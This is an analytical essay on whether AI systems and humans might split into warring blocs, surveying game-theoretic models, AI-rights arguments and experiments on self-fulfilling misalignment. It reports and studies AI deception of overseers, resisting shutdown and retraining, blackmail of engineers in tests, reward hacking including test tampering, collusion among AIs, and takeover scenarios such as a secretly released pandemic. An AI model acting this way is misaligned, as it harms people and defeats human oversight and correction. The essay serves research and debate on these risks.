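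Access to computer chips is the most plausible thing people could offer an AI system in an alliance. In the AI Futures Project's story, Elara-3 starts out less capable than Agent-4 but overtakes it because the United States gives it most of the country's computing power. People who control the chips can decide which AI system grows stronger, so even a system that doesn't care about them has a reason to keep them on its side. That reason disappears if robots can make chips without human help.

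People also have to know which AI systems are on their side. In the same story, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for misalignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. The human experts can't tell for certain which to believe. Rival AI systems could still expose each other's lies, and an honest one has the advantage of having nothing to hide. People would lose this safeguard if the rivals agreed to vouch for each other.

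An AI system's growing capability threatens some alliances more than others. If the system really valued particular people, it would get better at protecting them as it grew stronger, and would do so even if they were no longer useful to it. Its developer would have to instill that attachment, and check that it was genuine, while people could still retrain the system.

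## Whether the two sides would fight or bargain

If people and AI systems formed no lasting alliances and faced each other as blocs, they would want to use the same land, energy and computers for different purposes. That alone would not cause a war, because most parties in conflict avoid fighting for fear of what it would destroy. Nobody has observed a conflict of this kind, so the arguments about it rest on models from economics and from research on wars between states.

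### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein model the situation under current law as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player either attacks the other or ignores it. An attack is anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining AI systems counts as one. An attacker would try to make the damage permanent, because an enemy that survived could recover and strike back. The units in the table are arbitrary.

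| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI side gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI side, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

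Four assumptions produce these numbers. The winner takes what the loser owned, so a lone attacker gets more than it would at peace. Fighting destroys things, so the total falls from 6,000 to 5,000 when one side attacks. It falls to 2,000 when both attack, because two armed sides cause more damage than one. Attacking is also easier than defending, so a side caught unprepared gets nothing.

Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, so a different order would give a different game. For example, if a lone attacker could expect only 2,500, perhaps because its victim could usually retaliate, neither side would gain by breaking the peace. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, so the table is better read as a bad case than as a forecast.

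A human "attack" could be an ordinary business decision. A company whose AI system shares 40% of its goals would gain a lot by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The company would get the benefit, but everyone would face the risk that the old system resisted. Threats of punishment would not deter the old system from resisting, because a system that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose.

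The dilemma also requires the two sides to be fairly evenly matched. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the podcast host Filan points out that a side certain of an easy victory would prefer war to sharing. Salib agrees, and adds that the model also doesn't apply if AI systems are so weak that people can switch them off. Current systems seem to be this weak, since even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were soon shut out.

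### A right not to be shut down

If AI systems would fight because they fear being shut down, the obvious remedy is a law against shutting them down or changing their goals without good reason. Salib and Goldstein expect this to fail. Under such a law, people could still make AI systems work for them almost all the time. The AI side would then choose between attacking and obeying:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
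|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs obey** | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

When people exploit AI systems that don't fight, the law moves 1,500 from people to the AI systems. The exploited AI systems then do better by obeying than by attacking, and people do better by exploiting them than by ignoring them. The resulting peace is unpleasant and oddly fragile, because the AI systems would gain by attacking if people became kinder and left them alone.

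Even this peace depends on the exact payoffs. The law has to give AI systems more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting and leave people with more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring them, which is possible only if there is more than 4,000 to share. Salib and Goldstein reduce a lone attacker's payoff from 5,000 to 3,999. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the law can then keep the peace. Nobody knows the true payoffs well enough to tell whether such a law could work.

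The law would also lack credibility, because everything it gives to AI systems comes from people, who would be tempted to repeal it. AI systems would foresee this and might attack first. People do keep some laws that cost them money, including laws against cruelty to animals, but those laws have not stopped factory farming.

### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems private-law rights, above all the right to make contracts. The two sides could not use a contract to rule out war, because whoever won the war would control the courts. But a court could enforce small deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.

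Without a court, a small deal is a prisoner's dilemma too. Whoever receives the goods or the money first does better by giving nothing in return. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, while an honest exchange gives each side 3. If the victim can sue, the cheat has to pay compensation and legal costs and ends up with 2, which is less than the 3 from an honest exchange.

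A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 that a successful attack brings. But the two sides can trade again and again, while they can fight an all-out war only once. After 1,667 deals, each has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace their first table with this one:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs trade** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

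This is an assurance game, in which peace is best for both sides, but each keeps it only if it expects the other to. The more trade the two sides look forward to, the less they need to trust each other. The last column below follows from the payoffs in the table:

| Deals expected | Each side's total from trade | Trading is better if the chance of being attacked is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
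| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,334 | 10,002 | 83% |

Trade worth only slightly more than an attack would therefore do almost nothing to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger. They also think that granting the rights would build trust, especially if people did it early. People could take whatever a weak AI system produced, so paying for it would be a costly signal that they intended to cooperate.

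However, the model makes trade look better by leaving out discounting, the practice of giving a gain less weight the later it comes. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discount is small. If each deal counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal, or about 20% a year with one deal a day. An AI system that expected a newer model to replace it within two years might well discount the future more steeply than that.

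The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with a total of 5,000 however late it attacks. In the appendix's example, three deals bring each side 12, while an attack brings 10. But if the AI side could keep the 8 it had earned from two deals and then attack, it would have 18. If attackers can keep their earlier profits, only future deals give them a reason not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein accept that bargaining depends on neither side knowing in advance which deal will be the last. This could be a problem if human work stops being useful to AI systems. If both sides could predict when that would happen, each would have a reason to attack shortly before then, and to fear that the other would attack even earlier.

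Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But both sides in these cases were human, and neither expected the other to become many times more capable within a few years.

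Trade between humans and AI systems might not require new rights. Filan observes that suing often costs more than a purchase is worth, so buyers and sellers rely heavily on reputation. AI systems could likewise stop doing business with a company that cheated them. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly. Even then, he says, it depends on law, which doesn't yet protect an AI system's earnings.

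### Dividing the pot

In the payoff tables, each side has only extreme choices. In political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model, two sides can instead agree on any division of what they are fighting over.

Suppose people and AI systems are competing for resources worth 100. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of the resources, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning. The winner would get the remaining 80, so each side can expect 40 on average from fighting. Both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gives people more than 40 but less than 60.

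Whatever the odds of winning, some peaceful division of the resources is better for both sides than war. If the AI side's chance of winning is p and war destroys a share d of the resources, the AI side will accept no less than p(1 − d) and people no less than (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, which leaves the share that war would have destroyed for the two sides to divide. Goldstein gives three main reasons they might still fail to reach a deal: the balance of power may change, the two sides may disagree about who would win, and they may be unable to agree on limits to a war.

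### When the odds change

Suppose the AI side's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 90%. It can then expect 72 from fighting, and people can expect 8. A peaceful deal would give people between 8 and 28, less than the 40 they could have expected from fighting before the change.

The AI side could promise early on that it would always leave people 40. But once it was stronger, it would get 60 by keeping the promise and could expect 72 from a war. People would have no reason to believe the promise (a commitment problem), so they might attack while they still had an even chance of winning. The AI side might foresee this and strike first.

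This reason for war is stronger the longer the future is. Suppose that 100 units are available each year, that the AI side becomes stronger after the first year, and that an early war would permanently reduce the total to 80 a year. To avoid a war, the AI side could give people all 100 units in the first year and then 28 a year, the most it would later be willing to pay. If people fought at once, they could expect 40 a year. After six years, both choices give people a total of 240. Over any longer period, they can expect more from fighting, and no payment in the first year can make up the difference.

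States have sometimes acted on this reasoning. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that gradual changes in the balance of power are less dangerous, because the two sides can keep adjusting their bargain. Goldstein worries that AI will change the balance suddenly. Models have sometimes gained new abilities abruptly when developers trained them with more data and computing power, and AI systems could speed up AI research.

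Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power. An AI side that agreed to an off switch would become weaker and would have to trust people not to use it, while people would become weaker if they let AI systems improve themselves. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever gets the land is better placed to win the next fight.

Today, a developer that distrusts a model can withdraw it, so people can act early without a war. The dangerous period would begin when AI systems could resist but people still thought they had a good chance of winning.

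### Whether rights would arm the AI side

Giving AI systems private-law rights could shift power to them. A system allowed to own property could buy computing power, weapons and political influence, and might eventually use them to defeat people.

Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI side able to win a war might still prefer to trade. It would stop preferring trade only if it became powerful enough to win quickly, safely and with few resources, or if it had nothing to gain from people. They also argue that rights make little difference for AI systems much weaker or much stronger than people. In their model, moderately powerful systems without rights are almost certain to attack, so granting them rights would at worst delay the war.

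Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that delaying a war could be disastrous if an AI side used the time to become overwhelmingly powerful. Suppose people would have a 50% chance of surviving an immediate war. If that war is certain without AI rights, granting rights improves people's chances as long as the risk of a later, unwinnable war is below 50%. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20%, people already have a 90% chance of survival, and granting rights helps only if the risk of the later war is below 10%. Their reply therefore depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma they started with.

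They would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence. It could require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights. Rights would make such rules easier to enforce, because an AI system with property has something to lose. But fines would mainly deter systems that wanted to keep trading, and a system preparing for war might accept the fines and carry on.

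People could also make an attack less attractive to the AI side. Salib and Goldstein suggest that even an unreliable off switch would help, because it would make attacking riskier. Another possibility is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if the AI side took over. People could live without those chips much more easily than AI systems could. But any person or AI that gained control of such a system would have a powerful means of blackmail.

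### Disagreeing about who would win

Even if the balance of power were stable, the two sides might disagree about what it was. Suppose again that war would destroy 20 of 100 units, but each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects 56 units from a war. Together they would demand at least 112, so no peaceful split could satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements would be unusually likely between people and AI systems. The two have never fought a war, and test scores are weak evidence of who would win one. Weapons would also affect the two sides differently, since a virus that kills people does nothing to a computer. AI systems might also analyse the same evidence differently and reach different conclusions.

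People might be overconfident because they find it hard to see AI systems as anything but tools. If they were certain of winning, they would expect 80 from a war and offer the AI side at most 20. The AI side would refuse if it thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning. Each side would also have reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and the other would find those claims hard to check.

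Goldstein recommends better tests of what AI systems can do, more research on how they work internally, and war games that include them. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse information as people do, so that both sides would estimate the odds of winning similarly. These measures would help the two sides agree on who was stronger. But they might also reveal that people were about to lose their advantage, which would give people a reason to attack soon. Better measurement would therefore be safer if developers also limited how fast AI systems improved, as Goldstein recommends. He would also rule out letting AI systems improve other AI systems without limit.

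### Keeping a war limited

If a war did start, both sides could still gain by limiting it. Goldstein models this as another assurance game, in which a limited war gives each side 0.4 and a total war gives each 0.1. A side that fights without limits against one that holds back gets 0.3, and its opponent gets nothing. Holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other will probably hold back too.

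The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war without talking if they have obvious focal points, such as a coastline that neither army crosses or the rule against using nuclear weapons. These limits usually work because both sides have similar things to protect, so each can answer an attack on its cities by attacking the other's.

People and AI systems might have few such similarities. Any AI system could perhaps take part in the fighting, so there might be no AI civilians for people to spare in exchange for the safety of human civilians. AI systems might also have no territory, and the usual distinctions between types of weapon would matter less to them.

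Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities. Developers could keep military and civilian AI systems separate, or give AI systems physical bodies. The two sides could also publish a list of what the attacker would lose for each attack, an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. For example, the list might match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the AI side attacked that city. Unlike a city's inhabitants, the systems on those computers might be restored from backups elsewhere, so the threat would deter the AI side only if it cared about those particular computers.

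Some of his other proposals, including more trade and AI citizenship, aim to prevent war altogether. He also suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together. This conflicts to some extent with making them all reason like people, because people would have to learn to predict each system separately.

### A stronger side that takes only part

These models give people some ability to hurt the AI side. The economist Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether people could do without it. He imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson then makes people's position progressively worse:

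| People's position | Why the AI might hold back |
|---|---|
| They can punish theft | The punishment costs the AI more than it saves by stealing |
| They can't punish theft, but can move to a rival AI | If the AI takes too much, people leave |
| They can neither punish the AI nor leave | If people keep nothing, they stop producing |
| The AI has no long-term stake in them | People produce only what they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance |

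The case where people are trapped draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A passing bandit takes everything, but a ruler who expects to stay gains more by leaving people enough to make work worthwhile.

Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if the AI took nothing, and that output falls by one unit for every percentage point it takes. The AI gets the most each year by taking half. People then produce 50 units, and each side gets 25. If the AI seized everything, it might get 100 units in the first year and nothing afterwards. It would do better by taking half every year, as long as it valued a unit gained next year at more than three-quarters of a unit gained this year. People would survive, but on a quarter of what they would have had if the AI took nothing.

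For the last case, Thompson draws on Peter Leeson's research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Bandits can't steal goods that nobody has produced yet. If producers make only enough to live on, a bandit who wants more has to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome for people happens only if they can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares too little about the future.

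A fourth condition, whether the AI still needs people to produce things, matters at least as much. In the example, it gets 25 units a year from them. If robots could use the same land, mines and power stations to give it more than 25, it would gain by replacing people. Patience would then not protect people, because a patient AI would be more willing to spend several years building the robots. Thompson's argument therefore best fits a period when an AI is too strong for people to punish but still depends on their work. An AI that controlled the world's weapons and computer networks but had few robots might be in that position.

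People's opportunity to leave depends on rivalry between AI systems. If the systems formed a bloc, they could agree on how much to take from people, and nobody would gain by moving. The threat to produce less would also be hard to carry out, because millions of people would have to refuse extra work even though each would be better off accepting a private offer from the AI. And an AI that could watch every worker might force people to produce more, as slave owners did.

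### Two players or many

The payoff tables and the bargaining model treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another. Models of war often treat a state as a single decision-maker in the same way. But humans and AI systems might each include many groups that want different things.

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein defend the assumption that AI systems can be treated as one player. They think it plausible that only one AI actor will matter when the first AGI appears. Millions of copies would act as one decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. The first AGI might also attract so much investment that nobody built another. In that case, they write, the assumption might not be a simplification at all.

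This defence is reasonable for copies that share an impersonal goal, but weaker for copies that each care only about their own survival. The claim about investment also fits poorly with the race between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Salib and Goldstein describe. A company that came second by a few months would have strong reasons to keep investing, and so might its government.

Salib and Goldstein rely on the law to justify treating people as one player. If a company decides to shut down its AI system and the system resists, the police and other authorities will take the company's side. People may therefore act together, but the company gains from a better product while everyone else mainly bears the risk of war. A government could change the company's decision by banning risky shutdowns or making the company pay for the danger. Goldstein also warns that political leaders might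 blame AI systems for economic problems and start a war to distract voters.

A surprise attack would be harder to keep secret if it involved several AI systems. Suppose the AI side in the first payoff table consists of ten equal systems. Each has 300 at peace and would have 500 after a successful attack. People would lose all of their 3,000, so they could offer 1,000 to any system that warned them in time. That system would gain far more by accepting than by joining the attack. Private-law rights would make the offer more believable, because a court could enforce it. But the AI side could also try to buy help from people, for example by bribing someone with access to a data centre.

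An AI system might also divide its own side as it expanded. Thompson cites an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a superintelligent AI might decide not to seize all resources, because it would need other AIs to do the work and might be unable to control them. Thompson assumes his AI is strong enough to avoid this problem, which makes the scenario he considers less favorable to people.

More players also means more chances for someone to start a conflict. If each of twenty AI systems had an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 18%. Whether an attack led to a general war would depend partly on how people responded. If people would shut down every AI system after one attack, the other systems would have reason to join the attack as soon as it began. If people would punish only the attacker, the others could stay out or help to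 stop it. People would then need to know which system was responsible, and the company register that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose is meant to make this possible.

A peace agreement would be harder to make and keep if no one could speak for all AI systems. Those that refused to sign could go on fighting, and people might not be able to tell which systems had signed. Developers would also keep training new models, and unless they could train each one to accept the terms, people would have to negotiate again, possibly with a stronger opponent each time.

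## Whether such a split would be bad, and whether expecting it makes it likelier

Even a lasting peace could leave people worse off if they had to renegotiate it every few years with a stronger opponent. The worry about a split therefore doesn't depend on a war. It rests on four premises:

1. The interests of the two sides conflict.
2. The AI side's power grows faster than people's.
3. People can't win back what they lose.
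4. What they lose matters.

The conflict of interests may be small. A union and an employer want opposite things from every pay negotiation, yet both want the firm to survive. An AI bloc that wanted to find prime numbers would compete with people only for resources such as land, energy and chips, and might need little of them at first. But there are infinitely many primes, so the bloc could always use more resources, and the conflict would probably grow as the bloc grew.

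AI systems can multiply as fast as somebody can supply hardware, while a human population takes decades to double. But people have AI systems too. If one AI system in ten belonged to the AI bloc, the other nine worked loyally for people, and all multiplied at the same speed, the bloc would remain a tenth of all AI systems. It would overtake people only if it got hardware faster, if loyal systems changed sides, or if people couldn't tell which systems were loyal.

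Weaker groups have often gained power from stronger ones, as when women won the vote from parliaments made up of men. But the people in power usually needed the work or goodwill of those they excluded, disagreed among themselves about whether the exclusion was right, and eventually died. An AI bloc with its own robots wouldn't need human work, and its members might never die. The third premise is therefore probably true once AI systems can do without people, but doubtful before then.

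People could also lose power and still live well. Luxembourg could not defend itself against France or Germany, and its people are among the richest in the world. But France and Germany have good reasons to leave Luxembourg alone, and people would need the AI side to have such reasons indefinitely. A more radical objection to the fourth premise is that people alive today will lose control of the future anyway, because their descendants will take over.

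### Hanson's charge of partiality

The economist Robin Hanson makes this objection when he accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" it, or treating it as an alien group to be feared because it is different. He writes that "hate" and "intolerance" are not too strong as words for this attitude.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith (2024) reconstructs Hanson's charge as follows. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans because they think AI systems are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both beliefs are false, so he concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

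Hanson argues that AI systems will be less alien than people fear, and that future humans will be more alien than people expect. Developers will design AI systems to fill roles made for humans, so the systems will think and act roughly like humans, and laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Human values have changed enormously through competition, chance and economic growth. Hanson thinks reasoning played little part, and he expects the change to continue. In ten generations, our descendants' values might be as strange to us as those of an AI system.

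Carlsmith replies that fear of a difference is sometimes reasonable. Someone who likes murder is different from most people, and his neighbours are right to worry if he gains power. Carlsmith also points out that writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky don't mind that AI systems are made of silicon, and that these writers are generally willing to care about the welfare of conscious ones.

Carlsmith finds Hanson's case for human-like AI under-argued. A system trained to do a human job might do it well without having human values. The law protects people from the strong only if somebody can enforce it, and he thinks Hanson too readily assumes it would still protect them once AI systems held most of the hard power.

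Carlsmith concedes much more about future humans. He suspects Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by modern values if they thought them through, since even Aristotle might have come to agree that slavery was wrong. But suppose Hanson is right, and our descendants will create a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. Anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to control the values of future people as well as those of AI systems. Carlsmith finds that prospect uncomfortable, and thinks Hanson is right to connect it with the control of AI. He adds in a footnote that current AI training raises much more serious concerns about brainwashing than influencing which people come to exist does.

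He does not accept that we should therefore let the future take its course. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had stopped them from having their values, just as we are glad that the Greeks did not stop us from having ours. And if the Greeks would have been horrified by us even on reflection, it is hard to see why we should copy their restraint.

Hanson's point about descendants also applies only to worries about the distant future. Grandchildren with strange values don't usually kill their grandparents or seize their property. They take over slowly, mostly after the older generation has died, whereas an AI bloc could displace people who are still alive. The charge of partiality is most convincing against someone who would object to a slow, peaceful handover only because the successors were machines.

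### Rival factions

A world with several AI factions might be safer than one dominated by a single AI system, because each faction could stop the others from taking over. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett gives two reasons why AI systems might check one another. If an AI system told an accomplice about a planned takeover, the accomplice might expose the plan. And a system trained to catch deception in other AI systems would have no particular reason to stop, because it might not think of itself as "an AI" on the opposite side from people.

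Another reader replied that Barnett was assuming many of the systems were robustly aligned with people. Without that assumption, the reader thought, AI systems could fail to form a coalition and the result could still look the same to us as if they had. Something similar happened to Poland in the eighteenth century, when Russia, Prussia and Austria each worried about the others' expansion and preserved the balance between them partly by dividing up the country.

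The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar point in the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*. If AI systems don't care about people, all of them could gain by agreeing to wipe people out and divide up people's property, and he expects very competent systems to reach such an agreement. He also worries about pandemics, which don't make AI systems ill. Rival factions have good reason to stop each other from conquering the world, but much less reason to prevent a pandemic. More factions also means more systems that might start a pandemic.

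Factions are therefore safer than a single ruler if at least one strong faction has a reason to protect people, but only while the factions don't unite.

### AI systems with a just cause

If AI systems have interests that matter morally, an organised defence of those interests would not be purely harmful. Barnett appeals to preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences. On this view, he writes, it seems arbitrary to put human preferences ahead of those of similarly sophisticated AI agents.

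Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, set a higher bar. They would treat an AI system as a "subject" if it:

- acts on goals
- understands that others have minds
- is aware of itself
- thinks independently and develops norms of its own
- keeps a continuous identity
- has direct knowledge of its own mental states

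They think it would be wrong to use such a system merely as a tool for purposes alien to it. If many such systems joined together to stop companies from deleting them, counting only the companies' losses would be a mistake, just as it would be to judge a slave revolt only by the slave owners' losses.

Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge that nobody can verify from outside whether an AI system has direct knowledge of its own mental states. Developers can also train a system to claim almost anything. Carlsmith illustrates this with the Furby, a talking toy, which should not get a vote just because it is programmed to say "Biden".

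Moral status would make some of an AI bloc's demands just, but it would not make the bloc's rule good for people, or even good overall. Even a genuine grievance justifies only some remedies. A system might deserve protection from deletion, but that would not entitle it to anyone's farmland. Judging outcomes by adding up preferences also has the same problem as giving every copy of a system a vote, because whoever made the most copies would decide which outcome counted as best.

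People could still commit a great wrong by ignoring AI systems' just demands. Carlsmith worries that humanity will get its treatment of digital minds "horribly wrong" and thinks writers on AI risk pay too little attention to the problem.

### Making enemies by policy

People who expect AI systems to become enemies might treat them in ways that give them a reason to. Barnett describes how this could happen. He expects some AI agents to have goals of their own before any AI system is strong enough to take over the world. People could change or shut down these agents at any time, so an agent that revealed its goals would risk losing the chance to pursue them. It would do better to hide its goals or try to escape. People would respond by monitoring agents more closely, which would reward better deception, leading to what Barnett calls a "perpetual arms race of mistrust".

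Barnett proposes giving such agents private-law rights. Suppose an AI system of roughly human ability has only one goal, which is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it steals them, it might be caught and switched off, and would then get no more. If it can own property, it can buy them and has no need to hide its goal. If AI systems turn out to be aligned, Barnett thinks the policy would cost little, because they could give their earnings to people. He would keep some controls, and he wouldn't grant every right an AI system asked for.

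Mossakowski and Grass also think control could backfire. They quote the AI researcher Ward's warning that "unjust repression often leads to revolution", and agree with the philosopher Totschnig that trying to keep AGI under control might cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. They would reduce control gradually, as parents do with a growing child.

Byrnes compares Barnett's proposal to stopping burglary by handing the burglars our money. He argues that wherever the law draws a line, some AI systems will want to cross it. If they can't own property, they will look for ways around that rule, and letting them own it would only shift their efforts to other rules, such as a ban on releasing a pandemic.

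Barnett replies that people also want different things, yet mostly live in peace. He cites Fearon's argument that wars come from failed bargaining, not from differences in values alone. Some goals, such as stealing for its own sake, can be achieved only by crime, but Barnett thinks very few AI systems would have them.

Byrnes answers that human societies depend on people's strong desire to fit in, which AI systems might not share. He imagines an AI system that would double its wealth if certain people got sick and died, and that has a 40% chance of being caught if it secretly releases a pandemic. Even if being caught cost it everything, it would end up with 1.2 times its current wealth on average. Bargaining wouldn't help much, because the AI system would have to reveal its plan and demand money for not carrying it out, and if people paid, another AI system could make the same demand five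 minutes later.

In this example, the crime is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught rises above 50%. Legal rights would therefore keep such a system peaceful only if people were good at detecting crimes, which would require some of the monitoring that Barnett blames for the arms race. His claim that rights and controls can complement each other is more convincing than his hope that rights would remove the reason for deception.

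Byrnes's criticism doesn't rule out a self-fulfilling prophecy. Even if rights didn't prevent every conflict, harsh policies could cause additional ones. For example, if developers deleted every model that admitted to unwanted goals, they would give other models a reason to lie. But expecting trouble can also lead people to prevent it, as when they build a dyke because they expect a flood. Restrictions that work while AI systems are weak might keep a hostile bloc from forming. Barnett and Byrnes argue from incentives and examples, and neither measures whether harsher treatment makes AI systems more hostile.

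### Stories about hostile AI

The expectation of conflict could also affect AI systems directly, because language models learn from what people write about AI. A model that has read many stories about machines turning on their makers may behave like those machines in a similar situation. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The idea is disputed. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies it, says it is still "pretty hypothetical".

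The best-known possible case of expectations about AI shaping its behavior is a test in which AI models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being replaced. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed the behavior on internet text that portrays AI as evil.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that the model was relying more on its general idea of how AI systems behave and less on the character it had learned in safety training. The team also trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems that behaved well. The rate of blackmail fell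 from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

However, this doesn't prove that hostile stories caused the problem, because training can reduce misconduct whatever caused it. Kutasov and colleagues added stories about good AI but don't report comparing models that had read different amounts of hostile text. They also trained on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. This training contained no stories about AI, yet it reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

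Two other experiments varied the hostile text. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues reported training models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score, and the other said Claude never did this. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it.

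In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1% invented documents mixed in, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. AI systems made harmful choices in one version's invented documents and good choices in the other's.

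The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a good option and a misaligned one. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own.

| Test | No added text | Text about AI behaving badly | Text about AI behaving well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating by a Claude Haiku model (Hu and colleagues) | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
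| Cheating by a larger experimental model (Hu and colleagues) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Misaligned choices in scenarios the added text covered (Tice and colleagues) | 45% | 51% | 9% |
| Misaligned choices in other scenarios (Tice and colleagues) | 40% | 40% | 6% |

The hostile text almost doubled the rate of cheating, but most answers were still honest. Its effect on the choice of actions was weaker than it looks. The share of misaligned choices rose by only 6 points in the scenarios the hostile documents covered, even though the team had generated about 2,800 documents for each, and it didn't rise at all in the other scenarios. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaving.

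The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse. It made misaligned choices in 31% of the scenarios that the invented documents covered and 22% of the others, compared with 45% and 40% for the unfiltered model. But the filter removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile stories, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

### What later training changes

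After training a model on internet text, developers train it further to be helpful and avoid harm before releasing it. When Hu and colleagues applied similar training, the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, disappeared, but slight increases in milder cheating remained.

After further training, the model that had read Tice and colleagues' hostile documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read only ordinary text. The team suggests that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen it early. The benefits of documents about good AI lasted. When the researchers told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read only ordinary text. However, hostile documents had a lasting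 effect on some versions that read them only near the end of their initial training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason but gave them no safety training.

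On multiple-choice scenarios like those in the documents, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In most conversation tests, the versions that had read about good AI and bad AI scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the one that had read neither. The version that had read about good AI did better in a blackmail test, but the one that had read about bad AI did better in a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model more aware of alignment. It also warns that the models may have read too little of this text for it to have much effect.

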